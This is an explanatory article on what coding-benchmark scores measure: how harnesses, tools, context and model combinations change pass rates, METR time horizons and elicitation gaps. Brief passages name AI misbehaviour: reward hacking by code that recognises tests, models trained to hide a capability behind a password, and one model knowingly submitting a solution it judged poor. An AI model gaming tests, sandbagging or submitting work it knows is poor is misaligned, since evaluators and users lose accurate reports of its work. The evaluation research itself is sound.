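# Measuring what AI coding systems can do when they combine models, tools and repository context

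## What a coding benchmark score measures

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a procedure for deciding whether an attempt at a task succeeded. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks solved. The score measures a whole coding system, which consists of one or more models, a harness, tools and the information that comes with the task, although readers tend to attribute it to the model alone. A model is a trained network that reads text and produces the next action or piece of code. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The harness, which many sources call a "scaffold", is the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools, manages which text it sees at each step and stops it at some point.

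Most benchmarks test one model in one simple harness on self-contained tasks. Developers who want the most out of AI combine several models, connect many tools, allow internet access and prepare their codebases for agents (models that act in a loop with little supervision). How much a reader can learn about such use from a benchmark score depends on how the score is produced.

### One trial from start to finish

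A trial is one attempt at one task. Suppose a user of a Python library reported that its date parser crashes on 29 February. The maintainers fixed the bug and added a test for it, and a benchmark builder later turned the episode into a task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes in detail how that research organisation runs one well-known benchmark of this kind.

The harness first starts a container, an isolated Linux environment that holds the library's code as it was when the user filed the report. Epoch AI deletes all later version history from the container and blocks network access, since a model could use either to look up the maintainers' fix. The model then receives a prompt containing the report, some information about the repository, a list of tools, an instruction not to modify the tests, and a budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

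The model then works in a loop, writing some reasoning and one action at a time, such as a shell command to search for the parser. The harness runs the command, adds the output and the remaining budget to the conversation, and sends it all back to the model. The model opens the file, edits it, writes a short script to reproduce the crash, reads the error message and edits again. Because each call includes everything that came before, token use grows with the square of the number of calls. Epoch AI caps a trial at 2 million tokens of new reading and writing, plus 20 million tokens of text that the provider has already processed and stored. A model that passes either cap must submit its code as it stands.

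The system produces a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The grader, which decides whether a task is solved, applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set comes from the maintainers' fix. These tests fail on the old code, pass on the repaired code, and are hidden from the model. The second set checks that the rest of the library still works. The trial counts as a success only if every test passes, and nobody reads the code. A patch that repairs the parser but renames a method can therefore fail, because the tests still call the old name.

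A run is one trial on every task, and pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in a single trial.

### Repository repair and terminal tasks

The date-parser example follows the repository-repair format. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and made at least one failing test pass. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the maintainers' fix changes about 33 of them, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which 93 software developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests, though Epoch AI now labels even this version "Flawed".

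Terminal tasks cover work at a command line, such as compiling a program, training a small model or configuring a server. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a set of 89 hand-made tasks, each with a written instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution. The benchmark's reference harness, Terminus 2, types the keystrokes the model chooses into a terminal session and offers no specialised tools.

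### METR's time horizon

A pass rate of 60% on one benchmark and 60% on another have no common meaning, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed human working time as a common unit. They work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and their method has three steps. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks while METR records how long the successful attempts take. Coding systems attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from the human time $t$:

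$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log H - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = H$, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half. $H$ is therefore the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the system has a 50% predicted chance of completing.

The original suite had 170 tasks, from one-second multiple-choice questions to software jobs of around 30 hours, and human attempts at them took 2,529 hours in total. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. METR posts new measurements on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which has carried a warning since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

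The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long an AI works unattended. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, which is another common misreading.

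### The score as a function

For a fixed set of tasks, a score depends on at least six things:

$$S(m, h, t, c, b, g)$$

where $m$ is the model or combination of models, $h$ the harness, $t$ the tools (internet access among them), $c$ the context supplied with the task, $b$ the budget of tokens, time or money, and $g$ the grader. A leaderboard usually prints $m$ beside the number and leaves the other five to a methods page.

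The context $c$ can change a score substantially. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues ran their benchmark without any loop. A search program picked files that matched the words of the issue, and the model wrote a patch in one attempt. Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It solved 4.8% when given the files that the maintainers had edited, and 5.9% when those files were also cut down to the text around the edited lines. Changing only $c$ had tripled the score. The 5.9% is not a realistic result, because engineers don't know in advance which lines need editing. Simply adding text did not help, since raising the limit on retrieved files from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens lowered the score to 1.22%. Those models are long obsolete, but the results still show clearly that a score depends on $c$.

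Several of the factors that affect a benchmark score usually change together. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, task environments and token limits at once, reran the same key models and found significantly better performance. Nobody can tell from the scores which of the three changes caused the improvement.

From the function $S$ one can define two quantities, and much confusion about benchmarks comes from reading one as the other. The first is the difference between two models with all else fixed:

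$$D = S(m_1, h, t, c, b, g) - S(m_2, h, t, c, b, g)$$

The difference $D$ is the quantity to use for ranking models or tracking progress from one model to the next, but it holds only for the harness used to measure it. Pi and colleagues remark that effective harnesses are often specific to one model, in which case switching from $h$ to another harness can shrink or reverse the difference.

The second quantity is frontier capability, the best result that any available system can reach within a stated budget $B$:

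$$F(B) = \max_{(m,h,t,c)\ \text{available},\ b \le B} S(m, h, t, c, b, g)$$

The maximum is over everything except the grader, because maximising over graders would select the most lenient one. $F$ is the quantity that matters to someone who wants to know whether AI can do a certain piece of work at all, at a price they could pay, and who doesn't care which company's model does it.

Companies often report results for their own models in their own harnesses. The gap between two companies' scores then mixes differences in the model $m$ with differences in the harness $h$, and often in $t$ and $b$ as well. The scores also don't show the best a user could achieve by combining both companies' products, because neither company has searched for that system.

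### Why an honest score is a lower bound

Take any available system that costs no more than $B$ and suppose it solves 60% of the tasks. That system is one of the candidates over which the maximum runs, and a maximum cannot be smaller than any of its candidates. So $F(B) \ge 60\%$. (A measured score also contains luck, which repeated trials reduce.)

One system's benchmark score is a lower bound on the frontier, meaning the best score that any available system could achieve. A low score is almost no evidence that the frontier is low, because a different model, harness or set of tools might have solved the tasks that this system missed.

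The elicitation gap is the difference between what a system did on a test and what it could do with better prompts, tools or harness. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have in many cases found capabilities that earlier tests missed, sometimes long after a model's release. The study tested methods for closing the gap on models trained to hide a capability unless given a password, so the researchers knew what there was to find. An ordinary model's full capabilities are unknown, so evaluators can only estimate the gap by trying harder to elicit them.

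A safety assessor wants to know what a system cannot do, and a lower bound on its capability does not show that. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an *upper* bound on how well particular models will score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. To get an upper bound from a benchmark score, the assessor needs a separate argument that the elicitation gap is small.

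The bound also holds only if the score is honest. It fails whenever the recorded score exceeds what the system can do on tasks of that kind, which can happen in three well-known ways.

A pass may show recall or copying rather than problem-solving ability if the tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data (contamination), or if the model can find the solutions during the trial. Epoch AI deletes version history and blocks network access to guard against lookup during the trial, but these measures don't address contamination. Kwa and colleagues keep most of METR's tasks private for that reason. Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing results on issues from before and after 2023, and found little difference for most models. However, those models solved under 5% of the tasks, so the check had little power to detect contamination, and its result doesn't apply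 to current models.

Reward hacking means getting a passing grade without doing the intended work, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected values. METR searches its runs for reward hacking with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide which flagged runs to score again.

A developer who repeatedly adjusts a harness based on its score on the test tasks will end up with a harness that suits those tasks, and its score will overstate how well it does on new ones. Terminal-Bench is easy to overfit in this way because it has only 89 tasks. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents improved a harness by themselves. The researchers let the agents work on 36 of the 89 tasks and held back the other 53 for the final test. METR likewise chooses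 and adjusts its harness on a small development set before it runs the larger test set.

### The objection from the frontier

In the summer of 2025, shortly before the release of GPT-5, a commenter in an online discussion of METR's figures objected to how people extrapolate from them. The commenter argued that anyone who wanted to find the absolute frontier would use different models for their different strengths, work in a codebase well prepared for agents and let the agents consult anything on the internet, rather than test a single model in an empty codebase with limited internet access and a light harness. As evidence, the commenter said they had just replicated a newly published research result with about an hour of work and two hours of waiting for models to train. They thought they would have been much less capable with one model and restricted resources.

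In the notation above, the complaint is that METR publishes $S$ for one modest choice of $h$, $t$ and $c$, and that its readers treat the number as $F$. The logic is right, but the complaint is weak evidence of a large gap because it rests on one person's account of their own work, with no comparison run. There is some evidence against a gap due to the harness. METR (2026) found that the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex apparently did no better than its own default ones for the two models it tried. That check still had one model working alone on the same tasks, so it doesn't test combinations of models or prepared codebases.

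According to Kwa and colleagues, METR's longer tasks typically come with some code, data and documentation, and the instructions may point to sources on the internet, so "empty codebase" is not quite accurate. SWE-bench tasks start from hundreds of thousands of lines of code. METR's tasks do lack context in a narrower sense, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, a maintainer remembers earlier bugs in the same package and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

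METR acknowledges this limitation on its time horizons page, where it describes the tasks as self-contained and well-specified, unlike real work that draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a codebase. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who knew the code.

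Context helps both sides of the comparison, which complicates the objection. Good project documentation could raise an AI system's pass rate, and therefore $F$, so the commenter's argument is relevant to what AI systems can accomplish. But a time horizon measures success against human time, and humans who know the project finish much sooner. If both the system and the maintainer had rich context, the system's horizon could be longer or shorter than METR reports.

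Simple setups still have advantages, most obviously comparability, since $D$ requires a harness that stays the same while models change. Epoch AI chose tools with public specifications that have lasted, with small changes, through several generations of coding models. A system with three models and a router that chooses which model handles each step would need rebuilding whenever a model was replaced, and its scores could no longer be compared over time.

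Evaluations are also expensive. A METR evaluation involves six attempts at each task, about 1,000 attempts in all, and takes at least one to two weeks for a single model. The tasks cost even more, because someone has to build each one and pay people to attempt it. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, a METR researcher describes trade-offs between realism, diversity, and the costs of building and running tasks (METR (2026)). The researcher adds that none of the tasks involve going back and forth with a human, which is how a good deal of real development proceeds.

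Scores can also be hard to reproduce because web pages change, commercial harnesses update automatically, and a codebase prepared by one skilled developer reflects that developer's skill. A closed container with fixed software versions gives other researchers a fair chance of getting the same score.

Pi and colleagues predict that the marginal benefit of complex harnesses will probably decrease as models improve. If so, scores from simple setups would move closer to $F$. They did not test this prediction, and in the same passage they credit many of the leading results on terminal tasks to innovations in the harness. Comparability, cost and reproducibility are reasons to trust a simple setup for $D$, but they give no reason to think that its score is near $F$. Measuring that distance requires experiments that change one argument of $S$ at a time.

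## How much the harness changes the result

It is easy to vary the harness $h$ by itself: researchers keep the model and tasks the same and rerun the tasks with different software around the model. Many groups did this in 2026, and the gaps they report between harnesses range from nothing measurable to about 45 points. Most of the differences between their results come from which harnesses they chose and how well they connected those harnesses to the tasks.

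### The parts of a harness

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures around a model. Let $s_i$ be the state of a trial at step $i$, which includes the conversation so far, the files and the remaining budget. The first procedure, $C$, builds the text $x_i$ that the model will see. The model $m$ responds with an action $a_i$. The second procedure, $U$, executes the action, collects the output $o_i$ and updates the state:

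$$x_i = C(s_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid x_i), \qquad (o_i, s_{i+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The third procedure, $T$, checks the state and ends the trial when a stopping condition holds. The model appears only in the middle expression, and everything else is part of the harness.

The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of $x_i$, affects how the model organises its work. The prompts in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex instruct the model to keep to-do lists on long tasks. METR saw Opus 4.5 write a four-step plan in Claude Code, identify its solution as poor at step four, and submit it anyway. The METR researcher suspected that the model was averse to un-ticking finished items.

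Tool definitions describe the commands that the model may call. The harness sends them with every request, along with the system prompt, so a long set of definitions uses tokens at every step.

Context trimming matters once the conversation approaches the context window, the most text the model can read in one call. A harness can shorten old output, replace the history with a summary (compaction), or end the trial.

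Retries cover failed requests and replies cut off at the output cap, the limit on the length of one response. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that Claude Code prompts the model to continue after a cutoff, while OpenCode, an open-source product, does not, and the trial nearly always fails.

The stopping rule covers limits on steps and time as well as what counts as finished. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, sorted failed trials by how they ended. With the OpenHands-SDK harness, 6 of 50 trials with one model and 8 of 50 with another ended in a wrong solution that the system had accepted as complete. No trials ended this way with two other harnesses, OpenCode and Goose, where the system more often gave up.

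Harnesses differ widely in how much of this they do. mini-SWE-agent, from the group behind SWE-bench, is close to the minimum, while Claude Code and OpenCode are full products. Liu and Han measured how much text each one sends before the conversation even starts:

| Harness | Tools | System prompt and tool definitions | When the history grows too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | one shell | 800 tokens | the trial ends |
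| OpenCode | shell, plus file, search and edit tools | 7,000 tokens | automatic compaction |
| Claude Code | shell, plus file, search and edit tools | 16,600 tokens | automatic compaction |

### Studies that report large gaps

On the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 scores 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Submitters choose their own settings, so the two entries may differ in more than the harness.

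*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares harnesses on the same 350 GitHub issues in eight programming languages, with the same prompt, one-hour limit and grader. Many of the harnesses are general-purpose assistants, such as OpenClaw, that people also use for browsing and office work. In the first version of the study, the researchers ran five harnesses once with each of two Chinese models. The best and worst harnesses were 12.5 points apart with GLM 5.1 and 27.4 with Qwen 3.6-flash.

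The revised version covers seven harnesses and three models, with 22,050 trials in all. Each score is the mean of three runs. The largest gap is 24.3 points, again with Qwen 3.6-flash. The Hermes Agent harness has the highest pass rate on all three models.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes software engineering tasks, but also others such as cleaning sales data and reviewing claims against a company policy. A system earns partial credit for each part of a task it completes. According to Liu and Han, an earlier version reported a spread of 23.8 points across six harnesses. The current version runs seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general tasks, once each. The gap between the best and worst harness is between 5.0 and 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. Seven of the models also attempted 26 multimodal tasks, which have inputs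 or outputs other than text. On these tasks, Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw, a gap of 44.6 points.

### The rerun as a yardstick

A difference in results between two harnesses means little unless we know how much results vary between runs of the same harness. Models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of one configuration give different results. Liu and Han designed their study around this variation.

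The study ran seven models, from small open-weight models, which anyone can download, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode for each. It repeated the runs for every model in at least one harness, and for five of the seven in all three. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators had rated at more than an hour of work, and four also attempted 447 easier tasks.

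An outcome flips when a task passes in one run and fails in another. On the hard tasks, the median rerun flipped 13% of outcomes, as did the median harness swap. Swapping the model flipped 26%. Flips go in both directions and mostly cancel out, so pass rates change less than these figures might suggest.

If a harness is better suited to certain tasks, the tasks that only it solves in one run should tend to be the ones that only it solves in a second run. Liu and Han checked this with two Qwen models. Two harnesses disagreed on 12 tasks in both runs. The same harness solved the task both times in 5 cases, and a different harness solved it the second time in 7. When they compared the two models, the same model solved the task both times in 10 of 15 such cases. These counts are very small, but they are consistent with the flip rates.

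The larger task set compares three pairs of harnesses on each of four models. In eight of these twelve comparisons, the 90% interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero, which rules out a big effect. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, even though Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

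A single run can mislead even with hundreds of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that on its own would have suggested a harness effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two other kinds of work. On spreadsheet editing, all the harnesses scored within 2 points of each other. On data analysis, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

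### Vendors' harnesses against neutral ones

Anthropic and OpenAI build both models and harnesses, but there is little evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 does best in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The model solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, compared with 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the easier tasks, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead of both, but this difference was not significant after Liu and Han corrected for the number of comparisons.

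Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested the same idea on 80 tasks, 61 from private company codebases and 19 from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each ran twice in their vendor's harness and twice in deepagents, a harness that works with any vendor's models. The vendor's harness was 1.25 points behind deepagents with Opus 4.8 (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and 1.25 points ahead with GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to +6.9). The results show no average advantage for either side, but the intervals are too wide to show that the harnesses are equal.

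The Opus average also combines opposite results on two kinds of tasks. Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points on the repository tasks and led by 23.7 on the contest tasks. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the data and presents the pattern as something for a later study to test. The GPT-5.5 results showed no such pattern.

The result for Opus also depends on the rule for scoring slow trials. Arjmandi's software stopped each trial after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed by then. The neutral harness was slower and reached the limit in 32 of its 160 Opus trials, and 11 of those 32 patches passed. An early design document for the study counted timeouts as failures. Under that rule, the neutral harness would have dropped from 50% to about 43%, and Anthropic's harness would have led by more than 5 points. That drop of about 7 points is several times the measured gap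 of 1.25 points.

METR's February 2026 comparison measured time horizons for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and for GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Before every action, Triframe makes one call to the model for strategic advice, several parallel calls to propose actions, and several more to rate the proposals. It then executes only the highest-rated action.

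METR compared the harnesses with a bootstrap, resampling the data many times and counting how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples, nearly an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

METR's researcher lists several ways the test might have been unfair to the commercial products. They might have needed more tokens, but when METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the horizon barely changed. METR's versions of both products were "still rough around the edges", and the researcher thought that better prompting against giving up early might help moderately. OpenAI also had a variant, GPT-5-Codex, that might suit Codex better. The researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon, though even a smaller gain could be large. Finally, developers mostly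 use both products interactively, whereas the test had no user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many trials with a short report addressed to a user, offering, for example, to commit the changes.

Some evidence points the other way. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for jobs such as airline service and banking, compared its own harness with Claude Code and Codex. The vendors' products did better on average, though not on every task. The comparison did not equalise budgets, so some of the advantage may come from higher spending.

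### Pass rates and costs

Vats and Golev ran Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK with two models on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap came close to statistical significance. Token use varied much more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times Goose's 28,000.

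The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose solved about half its tasks in about 18 turns each, so 28,000 tokens per solved task comes to roughly 750 tokens per turn. That is less than the system prompt and tool definitions of mini-SWE-agent alone, and Goose is a much heavier harness. Its counter may well leave out text that it sends repeatedly. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust, but they name differences in token accounting as a possible contributor. Arjmandi's first manuscript contained an error of this kind, because its software counted reused text twice for one harness and once for the others.

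Liu and Han calculated costs by counting new and reused text separately and applying one price list per model. The most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, and 3 to 4 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. The extra spending produced no detectable gain. Lean harnesses are not always cheap. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lightest harness, mini-SWE-agent, used the most tokens because each step resends the history and it took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

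Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a harness called Pi on 642 repository tasks. The gap between best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. They also divided up the variance in whether a trial succeeded:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Task | 32% |
| Model | 2.7% |
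| Harness | 0.3% |
| Model–harness interaction | 0.36% |
| Remainder, which differs by task and trial | 65% |

The harness matters more than the 0.3% suggests, because pass or fail is such a coarse outcome that even a sizeable gap explains little of its variance. Inkling passed 84.1% of tasks in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode, but that gap accounts for only about 1.3% of the variance between those two sets of trials. The comparison between rows is more informative, and it shows that the model mattered about nine times as much as the harness. In *Agents' Last Exam*, which Liu and Han discuss, Sun and colleagues also found that the model mattered more, though the ratio was smaller, with 4.9 points across five harnesses and 16.8 across twelve models.

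### Why the studies disagree

Chance explains only part of the disagreement. Many of the early figures came from single runs, but when Zheng and colleagues repeated their study with three runs per configuration, the largest gap only shrank from 27.4 to 24.3 points.

A second explanation is the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenClaw with a minimal adapter and a full one, using the same model. OpenClaw scored 19.3% with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one, according to the study's revised figures (the first version reported 19.1% and 73.4%). The minimal adapter required the model to write its patch as text in its final reply, where a wrong line number or a missing line break makes the patch impossible to apply. The full adapter let the model edit the files and then extracted the patch from those edits.

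Zheng and colleagues used full adapters for their main comparison, so this fault does not explain their 24 points. But smaller faults of the same kind also occur in careful studies. METR found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces and line breaks, and rescored them. Dan and colleagues lost 13 trials because the version of a program that two harnesses put on the system's path differed from the one the grader used.

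The choice of harnesses accounts for more of the difference between the studies. Liu and Han compared three established coding harnesses, while the other two studies included harnesses that do badly with some models. On the general tasks of *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.9 in Goose and 34.3 in Nanobot, but between 58.3 and 65.1 in the other five. Without Goose and Nanobot, the gap between its best and worst harnesses falls from 39.2 points to 6.8, and the largest gap for any model is 9.5. Because this comparison excludes the worst performers after their scores were known, it shows where the spread comes from but isn't a fair estimate of the harness effect. Still, on such tasks a developer choosing among the better products faces differences of a few points, while one who picks a harness at random could lose half of a model's score. On the multimodal tasks, even an established product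 can do badly with a particular model, as Codex did with Kimi-K3.

The last explanation is interaction, which means that the effect of a harness depends on the model. Yao and colleagues measure it as

$$I_{mh} = \bar{Q}_{mh} - \bar{Q}_{m\cdot} - \bar{Q}_{\cdot h} + \bar{Q}_{\cdot\cdot}$$

where $\bar{Q}_{mh}$ is the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$, and a dot means an average over all models or all harnesses. If good models and good harnesses simply added up, every $I_{mh}$ would be zero.

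OpenCode is the clearest case. It trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on Liu and Han's larger task set, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. The deficit with Qwen seems to come from the output cap. Qwen's replies hit the cap in 52 Claude Code trials, and Claude Code prompted the model to continue. In OpenCode, 34 trials ended at the cap, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher cap, OpenCode's passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

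The same pairing of model and harness can rank very differently between studies. Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode was the worst of three combinations in Liu and Han's study, but the best of seven on the general tasks in the study by Yao and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and settings.

Interaction also affects the difference $D$ between two models. On Liu and Han's larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat Qwen3.8-27B by 2 or 3 points in mini-SWE-agent, about 5 in Claude Code and more than 13 in OpenCode. Each result is a valid measurement of $D$ for its harness, but a reader who saw only one would get a different impression of the gap depending on which one it was.

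Training can make a model dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han report that Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models varied far less between harnesses.

### Small context windows and models that do not reason

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a harness that differed in only one group of features. The control version kept the whole conversation in the prompt and ended the trial when the context window was full. The other version shortened old tool output once the prompt filled half the window. It kept the four newest results in full and only the beginning and end of older ones, with stricter length limits for older results. In one trial, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. It also detected repeated failures and prompted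 the model to try something else.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks under the control and 72 with the new features, using a context window of only 20,480 tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, with a window of 49,152 tokens, it went from 31 to 72 of 316 tasks. The same features, without retuning, also helped three other models in the small window. With a window of 262,144 tokens, results with and without the features were close on both benchmarks.

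Lewis tested the features as a package, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from shortening and how much from the warnings. Lewis also set the shortening rules partly through trials on the same families of benchmarks. Even so, the gap disappeared in a large context window, which fits the explanation that the control was running out of room. Current frontier models have large windows and seldom fill them on repository repairs. Longer tasks could bring the problem back, because a long enough history fills any window.

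*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that the harness has a large effect for strong models. Starace compared three harnesses on questions that require browsing and reading files, which is general assistant work and not programming. One harness was ReAct, another wrote a plan before carrying it out, and the third gave the model three roles, as planner, actor and rater. With Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best and worst harnesses were 28 points apart when Starace excluded trials affected by a software defect, and 14 points apart when those trials were counted as failures.

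Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores did vary less from one harness to another, with a rank correlation of −0.76. But Starace found the opposite among Anthropic's models on the harder questions, where the strongest model gained the most from the structured harnesses. GPT-5.5, though, varied by only 4 to 6 points.

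Two features of the experiment make the 28 points hard to interpret. ReAct had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, so the gap reflects differences in tools as well as structure. Starace also switched off reasoning, the thinking that a model writes out before it answers, for all models. A harness with a separate planning step may therefore have made up for some of the missing reasoning. Liu and Han found tentative evidence for this on their 45 hard tasks. When they switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mini-SWE-agent's score fell by 11 points, while Claude Code's and OpenCode's scores rose slightly.

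Starace concludes that capability numbers from one harness are "scaffold-conditional estimates". That is true however large the effect on GAIA really is. In practice, evaluators need to know when another harness would have given nearly the same number.

### When one harness is enough

One fixed harness is usually enough to rank models whose scores are far apart. Ndzomga (2026), as summarised by Starace, examined 33 harnesses over eight benchmarks and found that scores changed between harnesses but the order of the systems remained stable. For models within about 10 points of each other, the DeepSeek and Qwen example is a reason to try a second harness and to rerun the first.

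One established harness also seems to be enough to estimate, within about 5 points, what a capable model can do by itself on ordinary repository repairs. Yao and colleagues directly estimated the gain from choosing a better harness. They picked the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with a single shared harness, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points and left the average score practically unchanged. Testing on separate tasks matters because the best of seven scores on the same tasks would partly reflect luck.

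Newer versions of a harness do not seem to change the result much. Liu and Han report that Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) ran 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model and found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled.

Testing a model in only one harness understates its capability when trials fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability to solve the problem. An evaluator can easily check for this by counting how the failed trials ended. Overflowing context windows, truncated replies, patches that won't apply and timeouts all suggest that the model would score higher in another harness or with a repaired adapter. But they don't always mean another harness would help. When mini-SWE-agent overflowed Qwen3.8-27B's context window in 11 of the 45 hard tasks, the model also failed most of those tasks in the other two harnesses, without overflowing.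 If a model trained mainly in one harness, evaluators should also test it there before treating its score as a ceiling.

These results cover one model at a time. Triframe and Starace's three-role harness both make many calls, but always to the same model, so small gaps between harnesses don't set an upper bound on what a combination of models could do. In Liu and Han's data, swapping the model changed twice as many outcomes as swapping the harness. Some of those changes occurred because one model is stronger, but others were on tasks that only the weaker model solved, which a system with both models might also solve.

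## Combining several models on one task

A coding system with access to two models could in principle solve every task that either model can solve. How close it gets depends on how it divides the work between them. Developers use five main arrangements:

- A router picks one model, which then does the whole task.
- A cascade starts with a cheap model and brings in an expensive one if the cheap one seems to be failing.
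- In draft and critique, one model writes the code, another comments on it, and the first revises.
- A switching system changes models between the steps of a single trial.
- A trained orchestrator is a model that writes instructions for other models and decides what each of them sees.

Some systems combine models to score higher than any single model can, and others to get the same score at a lower price. In both cases, the maximum gain depends on how many of the same tasks the models solve.

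### How much a second model can add

Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 55, including 45 that A also solves. Then A solves 15 tasks that B doesn't, B solves 10 that A doesn't, and together they cover 70.

A system that always picked the right model would score 70. On the 45 shared tasks the choice makes no difference, and on the 30 tasks that neither model solves it makes none either. Everything depends on the 25 disputed tasks. If the selector is right on a share $q$ of them, the system scores

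$$S(q) = 45 + 25q$$

A coin flip scores 57.5, which is worse than using A alone. A selector that always picks A is right on 15 of the 25, so $q = 0.6$ and the score is 60 again. The second model therefore raises the score only if $q$ exceeds 0.6, and capturing half of the possible gain requires $q = 0.8$.

Real models overlap in much the same way. In *Scrouting*, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on all 266 Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Opus solved 158 tasks, including 44 that GPT-5.2 missed, and GPT-5.2 solved 139, including 25 that Opus missed. Together they solved 183, or 69% of the tasks, compared with 59% for Opus alone. To beat Opus, a system that selects between the two models' solutions would have to choose correctly on more than 44 (64%) of the 69 tasks that only one model solved.

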